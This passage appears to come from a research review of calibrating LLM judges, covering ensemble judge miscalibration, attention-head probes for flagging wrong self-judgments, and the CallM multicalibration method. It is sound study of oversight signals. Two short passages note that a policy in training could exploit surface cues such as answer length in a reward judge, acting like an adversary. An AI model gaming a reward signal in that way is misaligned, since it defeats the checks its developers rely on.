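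Judges that are well calibrated on average can also be poorly calibrated on the cases that matter. In *Cherry-pick Override*, a panel of three judges had an ECE of only 0.07 on claims whose evidence pointed one way. The panel wrongly chose a side on 28 claims with conflicting evidence, with an average confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.93 for its correct verdicts. Accepting only verdicts with confidence above 0.85 would have let through 24 of the 28 errors.

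### Signals from inside the judge

The probe had the lowest average error on three of the four tests. Two of these, the PPE tests, come from the dataset that supplied its training examples, so JudgeBench is the stronger evidence. The probe did worst on RewardBench because its confidence estimates were too low. Radharapu and colleagues see low estimates as an advantage where a wrong verdict would do serious harm, since the few verdicts the probe rated as high-confidence were more often right. The judges stated their uncertainty before the verdict, so the probe could also use what they had written.

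In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder compared a similar probe with the probability of Yes. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved maths problems and then judged their own solutions without reasoning. The probe read the outputs of 32 attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. The researchers measured how many wrong answers a person would catch by reviewing the lowest-scoring 5%. Only the order of the scores affects this count, so a badly calibrated score can do as well as a perfectly calibrated one.

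The probe caught more errors than the probability of Yes in all six combinations of model and dataset, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points. With Gemma 3 on grade-school maths, it caught 48.7% of the errors, compared with 26.3% for the probability of Yes. The smaller gains are partly due to a limit on how many errors the review could catch. With Llama on harder problems, about half the answers were wrong, so reviewing 5% of all answers could catch only about a tenth of the errors. The probe caught 10.1%, so almost every answer it selected was wrong.

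AUROC can obscure the probe's advantage at small review budgets, because it averages over every possible budget. With Qwen2.5 on grade-school maths, the probability of Yes had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.873 against 0.858), but at a 5% review budget the probe caught 40.2% of the errors and the probability of Yes caught 30.8%.

The probe's advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers trained it on one maths dataset and used it on the other. The probability of Yes, which needs no training examples, then ranked answers better in five of six cases. The models' numerical precision and permitted answer length also changed with the dataset, so any of the three could be the cause.

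A probe may also rely on surface features. A simple detector trained on the easier problems, using only seven such features, including word and digit counts, reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on the harder ones. Long solutions may often be wrong because hard problems need more steps, which makes length useful for choosing what to review. Used as a reward, the same signal would encourage a policy to shorten its answers. Gulati and Wunder explicitly exclude an adversary who manipulates the solutions, and a policy in training would act much like one.

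### Correcting confidence to reduce bias

A judge that is right 60% of the time when it chooses the longer answer and 80% of the time when it chooses the shorter one would be easy to correct if someone checked the two groups separately. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) builds on this idea by defining a bias as a systematic gap between the judge's confidence and human preferences within a group of pairs, such as those where the first answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family. Closing the gap in many groups at once is called multicalibration.

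The method, CallM, leaves the judge unchanged. It takes the judge's stated confidence that the first answer is better, together with a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. It uses pairs that people have labelled to learn where the confidence is too high or too low, then adjusts the confidence for new pairs. If the adjustment moves the confidence across 0.5, the verdict changes.

The researchers tested CallM on five preference datasets, with Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. For each kind of bias, they measured the largest calibration error in any group. CallM cut the median error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family, without information about which groups to look for. The largest reductions from methods aimed at particular biases were 36%, 22% and 31%. Adding group labels to CallM reduced the error for length by another 32% on average.

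Accuracy rose as well, by 4.6 points on average over the five datasets. On PKU, a set of 73,900 safety-related comparisons, it rose from 63% to 69%. The paper proves that accuracy must improve if, on the verdicts that change, the corrected confidence is far enough from 0.5 relative to the remaining calibration error. However, CallM learns from human labels and has information about the content of both answers, so it works partly as a small preference model. Some of the gain may come from this extra training rather than from removing bias.

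Correcting confidence within groups can therefore reduce bias where overall calibration does not. But the correction is fitted to human preferences, so if people favour longer answers for poor reasons, a corrected judge will favour them to the same extent. The correction also can't repair errors that the numerical summary fails to capture, and its guarantees are weaker for rare groups. A policy in training can make a rare cue common, so a developer would have to collect new labels and refit the correction as the policy's answers changed.
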